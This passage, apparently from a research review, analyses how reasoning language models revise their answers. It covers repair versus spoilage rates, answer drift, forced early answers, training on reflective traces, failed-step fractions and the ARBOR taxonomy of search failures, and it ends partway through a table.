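If the model had repeated each answer eight times instead of four, the 1.1% would halve and nothing else would change. That figure reflects how much checking the model does per correction, while the 15% measures how often it repairs an error. Papers use both denominators, and others. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), for example, divides wrong-to-right changes by all attempts, which would give 4.5% here. A reader who took that for the chance of repairing an error would underestimate it by a factor of about three.

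The most useful pair of numbers is the repair rate *r*, the share of wrong first answers that end up right, and the spoilage rate *s*, the share of right first answers that end up wrong. In the example, *r* is 45/300 = 15% and *s* is 15/700 = 2.1%. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced the same quantities under other names. Its Critique Score is *r*, and its Confidence Level, the share of right answers that stay right, is 1 − *s*. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, then

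final accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Revision therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* > *a* · *s*, or equivalently

*r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If a model is 70% accurate before revising, revision raises its accuracy only when it corrects wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% accuracy, that ratio must exceed 19. A model whose skill at revising stays the same can therefore go from gaining accuracy to losing it when the problems get easier.

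*REIN* (2026) trains models to reflect on a draft answer or abstain. Reflection corrected far more answers than it spoiled: it repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The repair rate was about twelve times the spoilage rate. Because there were about 3.3 right drafts for every wrong one, any ratio above 3.3 would have produced a net gain.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, found the opposite. Five models that don't write long traces were prompted to review their own answers. They improved 233 answers and worsened 342, a net loss of 2.1 points. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong, the main cause was that the model reported a mistake that wasn't there. The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones, which is the order the inequality predicts. The result shows that revision doesn't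 always produce a net gain, but it can't be carried over to reasoning models that revise unprompted.

Net accuracy alone would not show how many answers were repaired and how many were lost. On 1,000 questions, a three-point gain could come from 45 repairs and 15 losses, or from 200 repairs and 170 losses, and the second model would be a much better target for improvement. Losses are also easy to miss in a small sample. *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget* (2026) used 100 questions to compare two rules for ending a trace. For a Qwen model, one rule gained eight right answers over the other and lost none, yet the true loss rate could still have been as high as 3.62%. In a model that is right 95% of the time, a spoilage rate of that size would cancel a repair rate of almost 70%.

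### Answers between the first and the last

Comparing only the first and final answers misses any changes in between. With *BiVerify* (2026), a self-correction method for mathematics, 288 answers that started out wrong became right at some point. At the end, 261 of them were still right, but the other 27 had gone wrong again. A first-versus-final comparison would record those 27 as errors the model never fixed. The difference matters for improving the model, which in those cases needed only to keep the right answer it had found. *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "answer drift" for any trace that reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one. In 54 of 80 right-to-wrong changes that *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined by hand, the model explicitly abandoned a correct answer.

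A careful evaluation should therefore report the accuracy of the first and final answers, the repair and spoilage rates with the counts behind them, and the number of repairs that the model later undid. It should also give the number of reflections per trace and the tokens spent after the first answer, so that readers can work out how much extra reasoning each repair takes. These results should be in separate rows for each benchmark, because an average over MATH-500 and AIME combines a set where the model seems to correct two thirds of its wrong first answers with one where it seems to correct hardly any.

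### Forcing an answer early

Candidate tracking works only once the model has written an answer down. To look earlier, researchers cut the trace short, close the thinking and make the model answer immediately. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, did this every 2,048 tokens in traces from Qwen3.5-9B and looked for the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the thinking came after that point, and on a broader set that included science, logic and code, 64% did. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead used the first step at which a trial answer matches the final one, and found that 41 to 52% of the thinking came after it in five other models.

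These shares are mostly higher than the ones from candidate tracking. The models and tasks differ, but forcing an early answer would raise the figures anyway, because a model can often produce its eventual answer before it has finished deriving it. The early answer may also be a lucky guess, especially on a multiple-choice question. In that case the later reasoning provides the justification that the guess lacked, and it would be wrong to dismiss it as reflection.

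Forced answers are noisy too. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that the forced answer changed and soon changed back about three times per trace. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) forced an answer every 256 tokens and followed each change from wrong to right over the next four checkpoints. About 83% of these repairs lasted in a Qwen3 model and 82% in a DeepSeek model. The audit also checked 100 cases per model for disagreement between the forced answer and the last boxed answer in the trace. The boxed answer was right and the forced answer wrong in 6 of the Qwen3 cases and 24 of the DeepSeek cases. A later "repair" in such a trace may only bring the forced answer into line with what the model had already written.

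The two methods are best used together. Written candidates show which answer the trace has committed to, and forced answers show roughly when it could have stopped, but neither justifies stopping at that point. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) studied passages from 1,000 Qwen3-1.7B traces in which the model starts to doubt its work. The forced answer was already right before 42.6% of these passages, and the check left it unchanged in 97% of those cases. Yet returning the answer a trace had settled on, instead of letting the model continue, lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. The 97% covers only checks made when the answer was already right, so the benefit of checking has to come from the others.

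### Training on traces with more reflection

If reflection so rarely fixes an answer, a developer might want to remove it from the training data. The eight-model comparison tested the effect of doing so by fine-tuning two models on traces from R1. In one version of the data, each trace ended at the first candidate answer, in another at the second, and so on up to the sixth. Every version had the same number of training tokens, so any advantage from including more reflection could not come simply from training on more text.

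The models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer were 3.8 points more accurate on average than those trained on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 2.65 of those points, and reflection afterwards for only 1.15. The first answers took about as many tokens as before, but the extra reflection added 5,636 tokens to each trace the models wrote.

So the reflective passages were useful for training, even though the model made little use of the reflection it learned from them. The researchers suggest that such passages show a model several ways to approach the same problem, which is plausible but untested. The 1.15 points are also not negligible, since reflection added only 1.5 to 3.5 points in the eight models they studied first.

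They then asked whether more examples of successful correction would teach a model to correct itself. They took about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had produced both a trace with a repair and a trace in which every reflection confirmed a right answer. From these they built five training sets, using the repair trace for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the problems, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each.

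Fine-tuning the models to imitate corrections, at least at this scale, did not make them better at correcting. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points within each model, in no consistent direction. The chance that a wrong candidate would be replaced by a right one at the next step stayed between 5.0 and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6 and 4.6% for Qwen. One likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches the wording of a correction more easily than the ability to notice an error.

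The gains from reinforcement learning also came mostly from better first answers. The group compared two MiroMind-M1 models with their versions before reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion one, while reflection contributed an extra 0.1 and 0.3 points. The comparison covers one family of models, and other training studies have targeted revision more directly.

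### Stopping at the first answer

The same group's last experiment removed reflection during generation. They trained a small model based on Qwen3-1.7B to recognise sentences that contain a candidate answer, and used it to check each sentence Qwen3-8B generated. Stopping at the first candidate cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

A second small model, given only the question, then predicted whether it was the kind on which reflection corrects errors. If it predicted yes, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate. This version saved 24.5% of the tokens and lost 2.9 points. On MATH-500 it saved 37.6% and lost 1.4 points, while on AIME 2025 it saved 21.7% and lost 5.0. Other thresholds saved 12.0% with a loss of one point, or 40.7% with a loss of 8.1.

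The experiment is a useful check on the tracking method. By the count of candidate answers, reflection was worth 3.5 points to Qwen3-8B, and taking it away cost 3.8. The two numbers could easily have disagreed, for instance if most of the apparent repairs had been extraction errors, so their closeness makes the garbled-answer explanation less likely as a full account. (It can't rule it out, because a trace stopped too early also loses accuracy.)

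The loss in accuracy is also larger than "marginal" suggests. With the question reader, the model lost 2.9 of the 3.5 points that reflection had added, and its error rate rose from 15.3% to 18.2%, nearly a fifth more wrong answers. Saving a quarter of the tokens might justify that for a tutoring site, but clearly not for a bridge design calculation. Other stopping rules use signs that the model has settled on an answer, instead of relying on the question alone.

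### Revision before the first answer

Candidate tracking, like the Thoughtology taxonomy, misses the large class of revisions that a model makes before its first answer to the whole question, such as reformulating a sub-problem, fixing a sign or dropping a hopeless approach.

A trace that Vitenko quotes shows how much candidate tracking can miss. The problem, from AIME 2025, is to find the area of a heptagon, given that a certain quadrilateral has area 288. Qwen3-1.7B chose coordinates, calculated 624 for the quadrilateral, and inferred from the contradiction that its coordinates must be wrong. It then reached the correct answer, 588. Candidate tracking records nothing at the step where the model found the error, because 624 was never a proposed answer to the problem.

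Such revisions are common. *ReasoningFlow* finds 19.1 checks per trace in the middle of the working, compared with 6.1 checks of the final answer. When a mid-solution check corrects a step, the new version is more likely than the old one to be right and to contribute to the correct final answer.

*FoE* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a model's first complete solution with the later ones in the same trace. In the first solution, 67.1% of the model's responses to its errors were true corrections and 32.4% were fake corrections, which change the wording but leave the reasoning based on the original mistake. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct dominated.

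Most mid-solution checks still find nothing wrong. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which included checks of intermediate results, found that 85 to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the existing result. But as in the invented example, a model that makes twenty checks in a trace needs only one to catch a fatal mistake.

The blind spot also makes the training results ambiguous. Better first answers could mean that a model gets things right without revising, or that it has learned to catch its mistakes before it commits to an answer. The first answers did not get longer in the fine-tuning experiment, which suggests that the models weren't revising much more before reaching them, though they may have been revising better. Settling this would require labels for the text before the first answer, from models trained on each version of the data.

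### Prompting for richer reflection

Perhaps the checks achieve so little because they are done poorly. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the "Psyche" of Large Reasoning Models*, looked at what R1 and QwQ, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, do after their first answer to a mathematics problem. Mostly the models went over their earlier steps again. R1's checks corrected five failed answers, in each case by fixing the format rather than the reasoning. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong.

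The group sorts reflection into four types. Self-monitoring is checking the work so far for errors, causal attribution is explaining why an attempt failed, strategy regulation is changing the approach in response, and counterfactual thinking is considering what would have happened under a different choice. R1 does a lot of self-monitoring and little of the rest, but its causal attribution can be impressive. On the same heptagon problem, R1 had taken coordinates from the drawing code that came with the question, which gave the whole triangle an area of 81, less than that of the quadrilateral inside it. It worked out that the drawing used a different scale, dropped the coordinates and started over.

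Chen and colleagues took 62 failures that the models' own checks had not corrected and prompted for these richer kinds of reflection. The prompts corrected 43 of them (69%).

That is far above any repair rate from spontaneous reflection on hard problems, and it suggests that the model could correct many of these errors. It is weaker evidence that richer reflection fixed them, because the experiment had no comparison group that received a bare "try again" or a fresh attempt at the problem. A model that solves most problems of a given kind will often solve one it failed the first time. Asking the model to work out why an attempt failed also tells it that the attempt failed, information it never has during spontaneous reflection.

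Chen and colleagues applied the prompts only to known failures, but a user without an answer key would have to apply them to every answer. R1's accuracy in their data was 86.6%, so 134 of 1,000 answers would be wrong, and repairing 69% of those would gain about 93. The prompts would raise accuracy only if they spoiled fewer than 93 of the 866 right answers, or about 11%. That limit is well above *REIN*'s spoilage rate of 0.9%, so the prompts are worth testing on a sample that includes right answers, with a plain retry as the control.

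Newer models may also check themselves better. When Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, self-monitoring was more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones, which had not been true of the earlier models. The traces still rarely included attempts to work out why something had gone wrong. In 966 traces from competitive programming, the reflective categories were no more common in successful solutions than in failed ones.

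There is much less evidence outside mathematics and code. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave open-weight models interactive visual puzzles, where each failure came from one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. The models switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always because the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. Some had worked out the correct solution and then returned to their original belief.

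## Mapping how each revision relates to earlier steps

Most revisions happen before the model has an answer to the whole question, so comparing answers can't show what they did. To judge such a revision, a reader has to know which results the model had derived by then, which assumptions it was making and which possibilities it had ruled out.

### Why the wording isn't enough

A branch is a line of reasoning that starts from one assumption or approach and that the model can abandon or resume. Leaving a branch makes sense once it has failed, but it is a premature switch if the branch could still have led to a correct solution. The model may use "Alternatively" to introduce either kind of switch.

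*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace with one premature switch and one justified switch. Qwen3-8B is solving a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, and at step 66 it splits the problem into two cases. At step 86 it drops Case 2, which could still have led to the solution. It rules out Case 1 at step 112, so it is justified in moving on at step 113. Both switches contain a typical switch word, so a program that counts such words treats them alike.

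Repetition is also hard to recognise. Steps 87 and 88 of the same trace derive the result of step 68 again, but in new words, so a count of repeated phrases misses them. A measure of similar meaning flags step 88 but matches it to a recap of the clues at step 53 instead of to step 68. Even an identical calculation can be new work. If a model has to make 24 from four numbers and calculates 2 × 3 = 6 twice, the second calculation is repetition if it tests the same plan, but not if the 6 is part of a different plan.

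A useful map of a trace therefore records both what each step depends on and the order of the steps. *ReJump* (2025) records these separately, storing the steps in a tree and the model's moves around the tree in a list. Each move is labelled as a calculation, a check or a backtrack. Two traces can produce the same tree even if one explored it in order and the other kept jumping between distant branches.

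### The share of steps in abandoned branches

The simplest number to take from such a map is the failed-step fraction, which Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, define as

FSF = (number of failed nodes) / (number of all nodes).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, draws the graph. It makes one node for each distinct reasoning step, links each step to the later steps that use it, and colours successful steps blue and failed attempts pink. It must link a new attempt to the step it branches from, not to the failed attempt before it.

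As an example of the calculation, the invented trace about number bases could be divided into 11 nodes: the problem, the rewriting as *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, the trials of *b* = 10 and *b* = 11, the division with 54, the corrected division with 56, the divisors of 56, the sum of 70, the two checks of *b* = 21 and the final answer. The two trials and the division with 54 failed, so the fraction of failed nodes is 3/11, or 27%. If the labelling model treats the slip and its correction as a single step, the fraction is 2/10, or 20%.

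A step counts as "failed" here if it is abandoned, whether or not it is wrong. A trace that reaches a wrong answer without abandoning any steps therefore has a failed-step fraction of zero. Useless rechecks don't count as failed either, so adding them improves a trace's score. Ten more checks of *b* = 21, for example, would add ten blue nodes and lower the fraction from 27% to 14%.

Feng and colleagues compared it with two simpler measures, the length of the trace and the share of its text spent on review. An LLM judge labeled passages as review if they checked, restated or undid earlier material without moving the solution forward. Its labels matched human ones for nearly 90% of the text in 30 traces. The reported check on the graphs is much weaker, because it only confirmed that every graph compiled into a diagram.

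The comparison covered ten models, including R1, several Qwen3 and gpt-oss models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. Each model generated 16 traces per question for 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. To remove the effect of question difficulty, the group compared each trace only with the same model's other traces for the same question.

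For most of the models, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where its traces with more review were more often right. Of the three measures, only the failed-step fraction correlated significantly with accuracy for all ten models in both subjects, and a lower fraction was always better. The correlations in mathematics were clearest on the harder problems. How early the first failed step came made little or no difference.

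The group then tested the measures as a way to choose between answers. Each model wrote 64 traces per question, and a program picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025 this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over a random pick, usually more than choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review. Feng and colleagues present this as evidence that failed steps cause errors, but the method could also raise accuracy if failed steps were only correlated with errors. The comparison also omits majority voting, which needs no graph and is the obvious alternative when 64 answers are available.

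### Removing a failed branch

A second experiment came closer to testing the cause. The group took 80 traces by R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b that had ended in a wrong answer, and located the first and last failed branches in each. They cut the trace at the end of each branch and let the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch removed, and then with a short summary in its place. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

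| Model and branch | Branch kept (%) | Branch removed (%) | Summary instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

In these traces, the model had a better chance of answering correctly before the branch than after it. For R1, the summary helped almost as much as removing the branch, which suggests that most of the harm came from having the full text of the failed attempt in context rather than just a mention of it. For the first branch in gpt-oss-120b, however, the summary kept only a small part of the gain.

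The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success before a branch, and the branch is equally likely to raise it to 80% or lower it to 20%. On average, the branch doesn't change the chance of success. But the chance fell to 20% in four fifths of the traces that end in a wrong answer, so the average chance after the branch in those traces is only 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. Removing the branch would therefore appear to raise accuracy from 32% to 50% in these traces, and to lower it from 68% to 50% in traces that ended in a right answer.

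Some of the gain in the table must come from this selection, but the published results don't show how much. Running the edit on a random sample of traces, both correct and incorrect, would show this. Until then, the experiment shows that particular failed branches did harm, but it doesn't establish their average effect.

Results from two related methods agree with the correlations, but they also leave the question of cause open. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) turns traces into trees and trains a neural network to predict from the tree whether the answer is right. It linked failure to several patterns, including too much branching. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) labels nodes as progress or review and removes the review nodes that contribute least, which shortens traces without reducing accuracy. Its stated limitations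 include the coarseness of using only two labels.

### Returning to the same internal state

In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that cyclic reasoning is a sign of a better model. They build their graph from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token.

1. They split the trace at line breaks and treat each line as a step.
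2. For each step, they average the hidden states of its tokens at a layer 90% of the way through the model.
3. A clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts the averages from all the questions in a test into 200 groups of similar ones. Each group is a node.
4. They link the nodes in the order in which the trace visits them.

A cycle is a return to an earlier node after visiting a different one. The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and the version of it distilled from R1. The distilled model's graphs contained about five cycles per question, far more than the base model's. Cycles were also more common on harder tests, and larger, more accurate distilled models tended to have more of them.

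The 14-billion-parameter model didn't fit this pattern. It was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter model, even though all of its graphs contained a cycle and not all of the larger model's did. Minegishi and colleagues found that the smaller model kept switching between languages in its traces, so they concluded that some cycles are useless.

The contents of the nodes suggest that many other cycles may not be revisions. One node contains both "Total chairs: 22 + 66 = 88" and "Total sofas: 20 + 64 = 84". These are different additions, so a trace that does one and then the other completes a "cycle" without going back to earlier work. The node reflects what kind of step the model is taking, and only loosely what the step is about.

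Long traces would also produce cycles by chance. If each step fell into one of 200 groups at random, a trace would have about a 50% chance of returning to an earlier group within 17 steps, and would almost certainly do so within 100. Reasoning models write many more steps than base models, so length could explain part of the difference, as it could for R1's repetition rate.

This largely explains why the two groups disagree about returning to earlier steps. Feng and colleagues count text that checks or undoes earlier work, and nodes in branches the model abandoned. Minegishi and colleagues count returns to a similar internal state, which can happen during steady progress.

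The groups also differ in whether they compare models or traces from the same model. A 32-billion-parameter model returns to earlier steps more often and solves more problems than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but its own best traces could still be the ones with the fewest returns. When Feng and colleagues compared the averages of their ten models instead of traces for the same question, the clear patterns for length and review disappeared.

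The comparison within a question is the relevant one for judging whether a particular revision helped. The cycle counts are better evidence that reasoning training changes how a model works than that any given return is useful.

### What a systematic search requires

Neither measure shows how much exploration a problem needs. An abandoned branch may be a waste of time or the way the model ruled out a possibility. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) try to distinguish the two by treating a problem as a set of states with permitted moves between them. They call a search systematic if it meets three conditions.

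- **Validity:** every move is one that the problem permits.
- **Effectiveness:** the search reaches at least one solution.
- **Necessity:** no state is superfluous. Removing it would make the search invalid, or lose a solution or a dead end.

A step that reaches a dead end can still pass the test of necessity, because it eliminates an alternative. In the number-base trace, the trials of *b* = 10 and *b* = 11 pass because each rules out a candidate, although the failed-step fraction counts both as failed steps. The second check of *b* = 21 fails the test because nothing would be lost without it.

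Lu and colleagues call a search "wandering" if it breaks any of the conditions. This standard is much stricter than the three tests of progress described earlier, because a single unneeded check makes an otherwise perfect solution count as wandering.

Their best argument is about omissions. Suppose a solution lies at the end of a path with *n* branches, and the model visits each branch it needs with probability *q*. If there are *m* solutions, and the model finds or misses each one independently, then the chance of finding at least one is

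*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*ⁿ)ᵐ.

With a single solution, the probability of success is *q*ⁿ. A model that visits each needed branch 95% of the time succeeds on 60% of problems with 10 branches, but on only 8% of those with 50.

More solutions hide the weakness for a while. With ten of them, the same model finds one almost every time at 10 branches, still manages 55% at 50, and drops to 6% at 100. A benchmark of short problems could therefore make a careless searcher look thorough. (The formula is somewhat generous, because solutions in the same part of a tree share branches, and one omission can lose several of them at once.)

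The same arithmetic shows what revision could be worth. If the model took a second look at every branch, and that look was independent of the first, it would miss a branch only 0.25% of the time. Success with 50 branches would rise from 8% to 88%. A second look that repeats the first one's reasoning would add nothing. In one attempt to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, later tried 12 + 13 + 2 − 8, and then went back to the first version more than once. A record of the numbers it had already combined would have prevented this. (One solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12).)

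To see how thorough real models are, Lu and colleagues asked six of them, from an 8-billion-parameter distilled model to OpenAI's o3, to list all the distinct orderings of a list with repeated items. As the number of orderings grew, every model found a smaller share of them, and the smaller models declined sooner. Those models are well over a year old. The task also tests coverage well but understates problem-solving ability, because it demands every solution and most problems need only one.

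Lu and colleagues also saw models drop promising lines of reasoning halfway through, but left this out of their list of failures because they found it hard to define and detect. Detecting it requires knowing whether the abandoned line would have worked.

### How ARBOR tracks the state of a solution

ARBOR, published in October 2026, gets that knowledge by studying puzzles in which a computer can check whether a solution is still reachable. It has three parts.

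**The parser** is a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, that labels each step as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying a result, pruning (ruling out) an option, confirming an answer, restating something or making a remark with no content. It also translates each step's content into a fixed notation, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact.

**The engine** is an ordinary program that builds a tree from these labels, and the same labels always produce the same tree. Each node holds a result or hypothesis and everything established on the way to it. For each new step, the engine finds the node that the step refers to and updates the tree.

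**The oracles** are programs that encode the puzzle's rules. They test whether a derived fact follows from earlier steps, whether a correct solution is still reachable from a given node, and whether a proposed answer is right. A branch is dead if no correct solution is reachable from it, even if the model hasn't identified it as dead.

The trace for one puzzle shows how the parts work together. Qwen3-8B has to make 24 from 1, 7, 8 and 12. At step 11 it considers 12 × 2 and looks for a way to get 2 from 1 and 7. It tries 7 − 1 = 6, then checks whether 7 minus something could be 2. Then it writes, "Alternatively, maybe using 8 and 12 together," and calculates 12 − 8 = 4.

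The parser labels the last step as a derivation. The engine finds that this step restarts from the original four numbers without settling whether the 12 × 2 plan could work. The oracle checks whether 1, 7 and 8 can make 2 and finds that they can, since 8 − 7 + 1 = 2. The model had left out the 8, which was still available. ARBOR therefore records a branch abandonment. If no combination had worked, ARBOR would have recorded the same text as a justified switch.

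Li and colleagues applied this to 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B on three kinds of puzzle. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles about rows of houses, the 24 Game is the arithmetic puzzle just described, and PlanBench asks for a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks into a given arrangement. The model solved 70% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, 78% of the 24 Game puzzles and 26% of the PlanBench puzzles. It ran out of tokens before answering in 27% of the ZebraLogic traces.

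### What each kind of failure costs

ARBOR distinguishes eleven failure types in three groups. The table gives three measures for each type, pooled over the puzzles. The first is the share of all tokens that are in the failing steps. The second is the median share of a trace taken up by the stretch that one failure starts. For an abandoned branch, that stretch is everything until the model returns to the branch, or until the trace ends if it never does. For an unsupported derivation, it is everything built on that derivation.

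The third is an odds ratio. A value of 2.9 means that, among traces of the same length on the same kind of puzzle, the odds of a wrong answer are 2.9 times as high in traces with the failure as in those without it. This figure excludes traces that ran out of tokens.

| Group | Failure: the model … | Own tokens (%) | Stretch opened (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | derives a result it already has | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
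| Repetition | works from a hypothesis it has rejected | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Repetition | verifies a result again when nothing has changed | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Repetition | sets a subgoal again without progress on it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.28 |
| Underthinking | abandons a branch that could still succeed | 0.3 | 20.8 | 1.07 |
| Underthinking | drops a subgoal it could still achieve | 0.06 | 46.7 | 1.24 |
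| Underthinking | searches or checks further while holding a correct solution | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Unsupported deduction | commits to an answer its own results contradict | 0.04 | 4.9 | 10.12 |
| Unsupported deduction | derives something its results don't permit | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.90 |
| Unsupported deduction | rejects a viable branch for a false reason | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.87 |
| Unsupported deduction | records a wrong verdict from a check | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.70 |

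All four types of repetition together account for at most 3.4% of the tokens. Verifying a result again reversed the verdict in 0.5% of cases on ZebraLogic, 0.8% on the 24 Game and 4.9% on PlanBench. When the verdict did change, the model often acted on it, ruling something out within ten steps in 38 to 71% of cases. A model that has found a correct solution tends to check it several times, so the rechecks are partly a consequence of success, and the low odds ratio of 0.37 doesn't mean that rechecking made answers right.

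Definitions explain much of the difference between this result and the eight-model comparison, where reflection took up 17 to 48% of the tokens. ARBOR counts only steps that repeat a derivation, a verification or a subgoal, and labels plain restatements separately. In traces that ended correctly, about 40% of the tokens came after the model first reached a correct solution, but ARBOR's repetition labels cover only a small part of that text.

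On ZebraLogic, traces that ran out of tokens spent 58% of them on dead-branch steps that carried no failure label, compared with 25% in traces that finished. Li and colleagues estimate, based on finished traces for the same question, that removing every repetition would have let only about 2% of the unfinished traces finish. In these puzzles, unlabeled work on dead branches used far more tokens than repeated checking, even though such work can look like progress and a fourth "let me check again" looks like a waste of time.

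**Abandoned branches waste search effort but seldom keep the model from reaching the answer.** The model returned to an abandoned branch in 71% of cases on the 24 Game, 43% on ZebraLogic and 22% on PlanBench, and when it didn't, it often reached the answer another way. That is why the odds ratio for this type is close to 1.

The 20.8% figure is probably too high an estimate of the search wasted by leaving a good branch. If the model never returns to that branch and solves the puzzle by another route, every step of the successful route still counts toward the 20.8%. The figure is best read as the share of work done away from the branch, some of which was useful.

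Leaving a finished solution is more serious than leaving an unfinished branch. Of the failing traces, 17% on ZebraLogic, 31% on the 24 Game and 15% on PlanBench had contained a correct, complete solution at some point. The model almost always carried on without having rejected that solution after a check, and most of these traces then ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. The odds ratio of 0.08 does not reflect this problem, because a model has to find a correct solution before it can leave one, and most traces that find one end correctly.

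**Unsupported deductions reduce correctness.** The odds ratio of 10.12 for committing to a contradicted answer is largely circular, because the label applies when the answer fails the oracle's test. Counting only mid-trace commitments that the model later revised lowers it to 2.11.

The figure of 2.90 for unsupported derivations is better evidence, and it rises to 4.57 when the comparison is between traces for the same puzzle. On the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on an unsupported derivation, compared with 1% of right ones. The figures were 79% and 13% on PlanBench, and 35% and 15% on ZebraLogic.

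The model never checked 40 to 59% of these faulty steps, depending on the puzzle. When it did check one, the first check accepted the step as correct in 49% of cases on PlanBench, 57% on the 24 Game and 89% on ZebraLogic. In one trace, Qwen3-8B has to make 24 from 4, 6, 8 and 10. It calculates 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, using the 8 twice. When it checks this attempt, it rejects it because the 4 is left over, but misses the repeated 8.

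So the model often checks results that are already sound and too rarely checks the steps that go wrong. A rule that only reduced checking would save little in these puzzles. Moving some checks to new, unverified derivations looks more promising, though Li and colleagues have not tested any such rule.

If abandoning a good branch rarely makes the model miss the correct answer, a high failed-step fraction may predict failure because it reflects the mistakes that led the model into dead branches. That is a guess, because nobody has used the same traces to measure both this fraction and how often abandoning a good branch leads to a wrong answer.

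### How far to trust the labels

Four researchers in language processing reviewed steps that ARBOR or a simpler method had flagged, and judged whether each step showed the failure it was flagged for. The table gives the share they confirmed.

| Failure | ARBOR (%) | Simpler methods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 64 | 49 (repeated phrases), 62 (similar meaning) |
| Abandoned branch or subgoal | 32 | 27 (switch words) |
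| Continuing after a correct solution | 77 | 11 (text after the answer) |
| Unsupported deduction | 78 | 9 (a model trained to score steps), 11 (low token probability) |

ARBOR does much better on the last two. On repetition, it does about as well as a measure of similar meaning, though that measure found more of the confirmed cases (45%, against 37% for ARBOR). On abandonment, both methods are wrong more often than right. The 32% is 14 confirmed steps out of 44 and the 27% is 12 out of 44, so the gap could easily be chance.

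This matters for the finding that abandoning a branch seldom leads to a wrong answer. If two thirds of the steps it is based on aren't premature switches, they would dilute a real effect on accuracy and move the odds ratio towards 1. However, the oracle can calculate whether a branch was still open, which human readers often can't tell from the text. When the annotators couldn't decide about 11 of the steps, Li and colleagues showed them the oracle's result and the history of the branch. The annotators then settled nine of the cases and agreed with the oracle on seven. The finding about abandoned branches is plausible but the least secure of the three.

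The tree shows that switch words are an unreliable sign of abandonment. Half of the steps containing one left a branch that was already dead, and ARBOR labels only 3% of the steps containing one as an abandonment. Penalizing these words would therefore suppress justified switches about as often as switches away from live branches.

Errors also arise earlier, in the parser. It chose an acceptable label for at least 89% of steps on each kind of puzzle, but it got the full content exactly right in only 78 to 85% of the steps that had any. Li and colleagues measured this accuracy on the same traces they had used to develop the parser, and a review on fresh traces was still under way when they published. One wrong entry can affect later labels, because the engine places each new step in the tree it has built so far.

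All the traces come from the Qwen3 family, and the parser would need retuning for another family. Unsupported derivations were less common in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with little further change at 32 billion. Abandoned branches were about equally common at all three sizes.

The method also needs a finite problem with checkable rules. For mathematical proofs and open-ended questions, there is no program that can check whether an abandoned approach would have worked. In competition mathematics, where most of the research on revision takes place, one could estimate this by resampling, which means returning to the point where the model switched and having it continue the abandoned approach many times. But if those attempts failed, it might only be because this model couldn't make the approach work, so the estimate would always depend on the model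 used.

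## Estimating the effect on accuracy when hard problems provoke more revision

For most questions, no program can check whether a revision was a good idea, so researchers usually collect many traces and compare how often those with a revision and those without one reach the right answer. This comparison can be made for any question with a known answer, but it can mislead because a model revises most when the question is hard or when it has already made a mistake, and both also lower its accuracy.

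### How a useful revision can look harmful

Suppose a model writes 100 traces on easy questions and 100 on hard ones, with these results:

| Questions | Right without revision | Right with revision |
|---|---|---|
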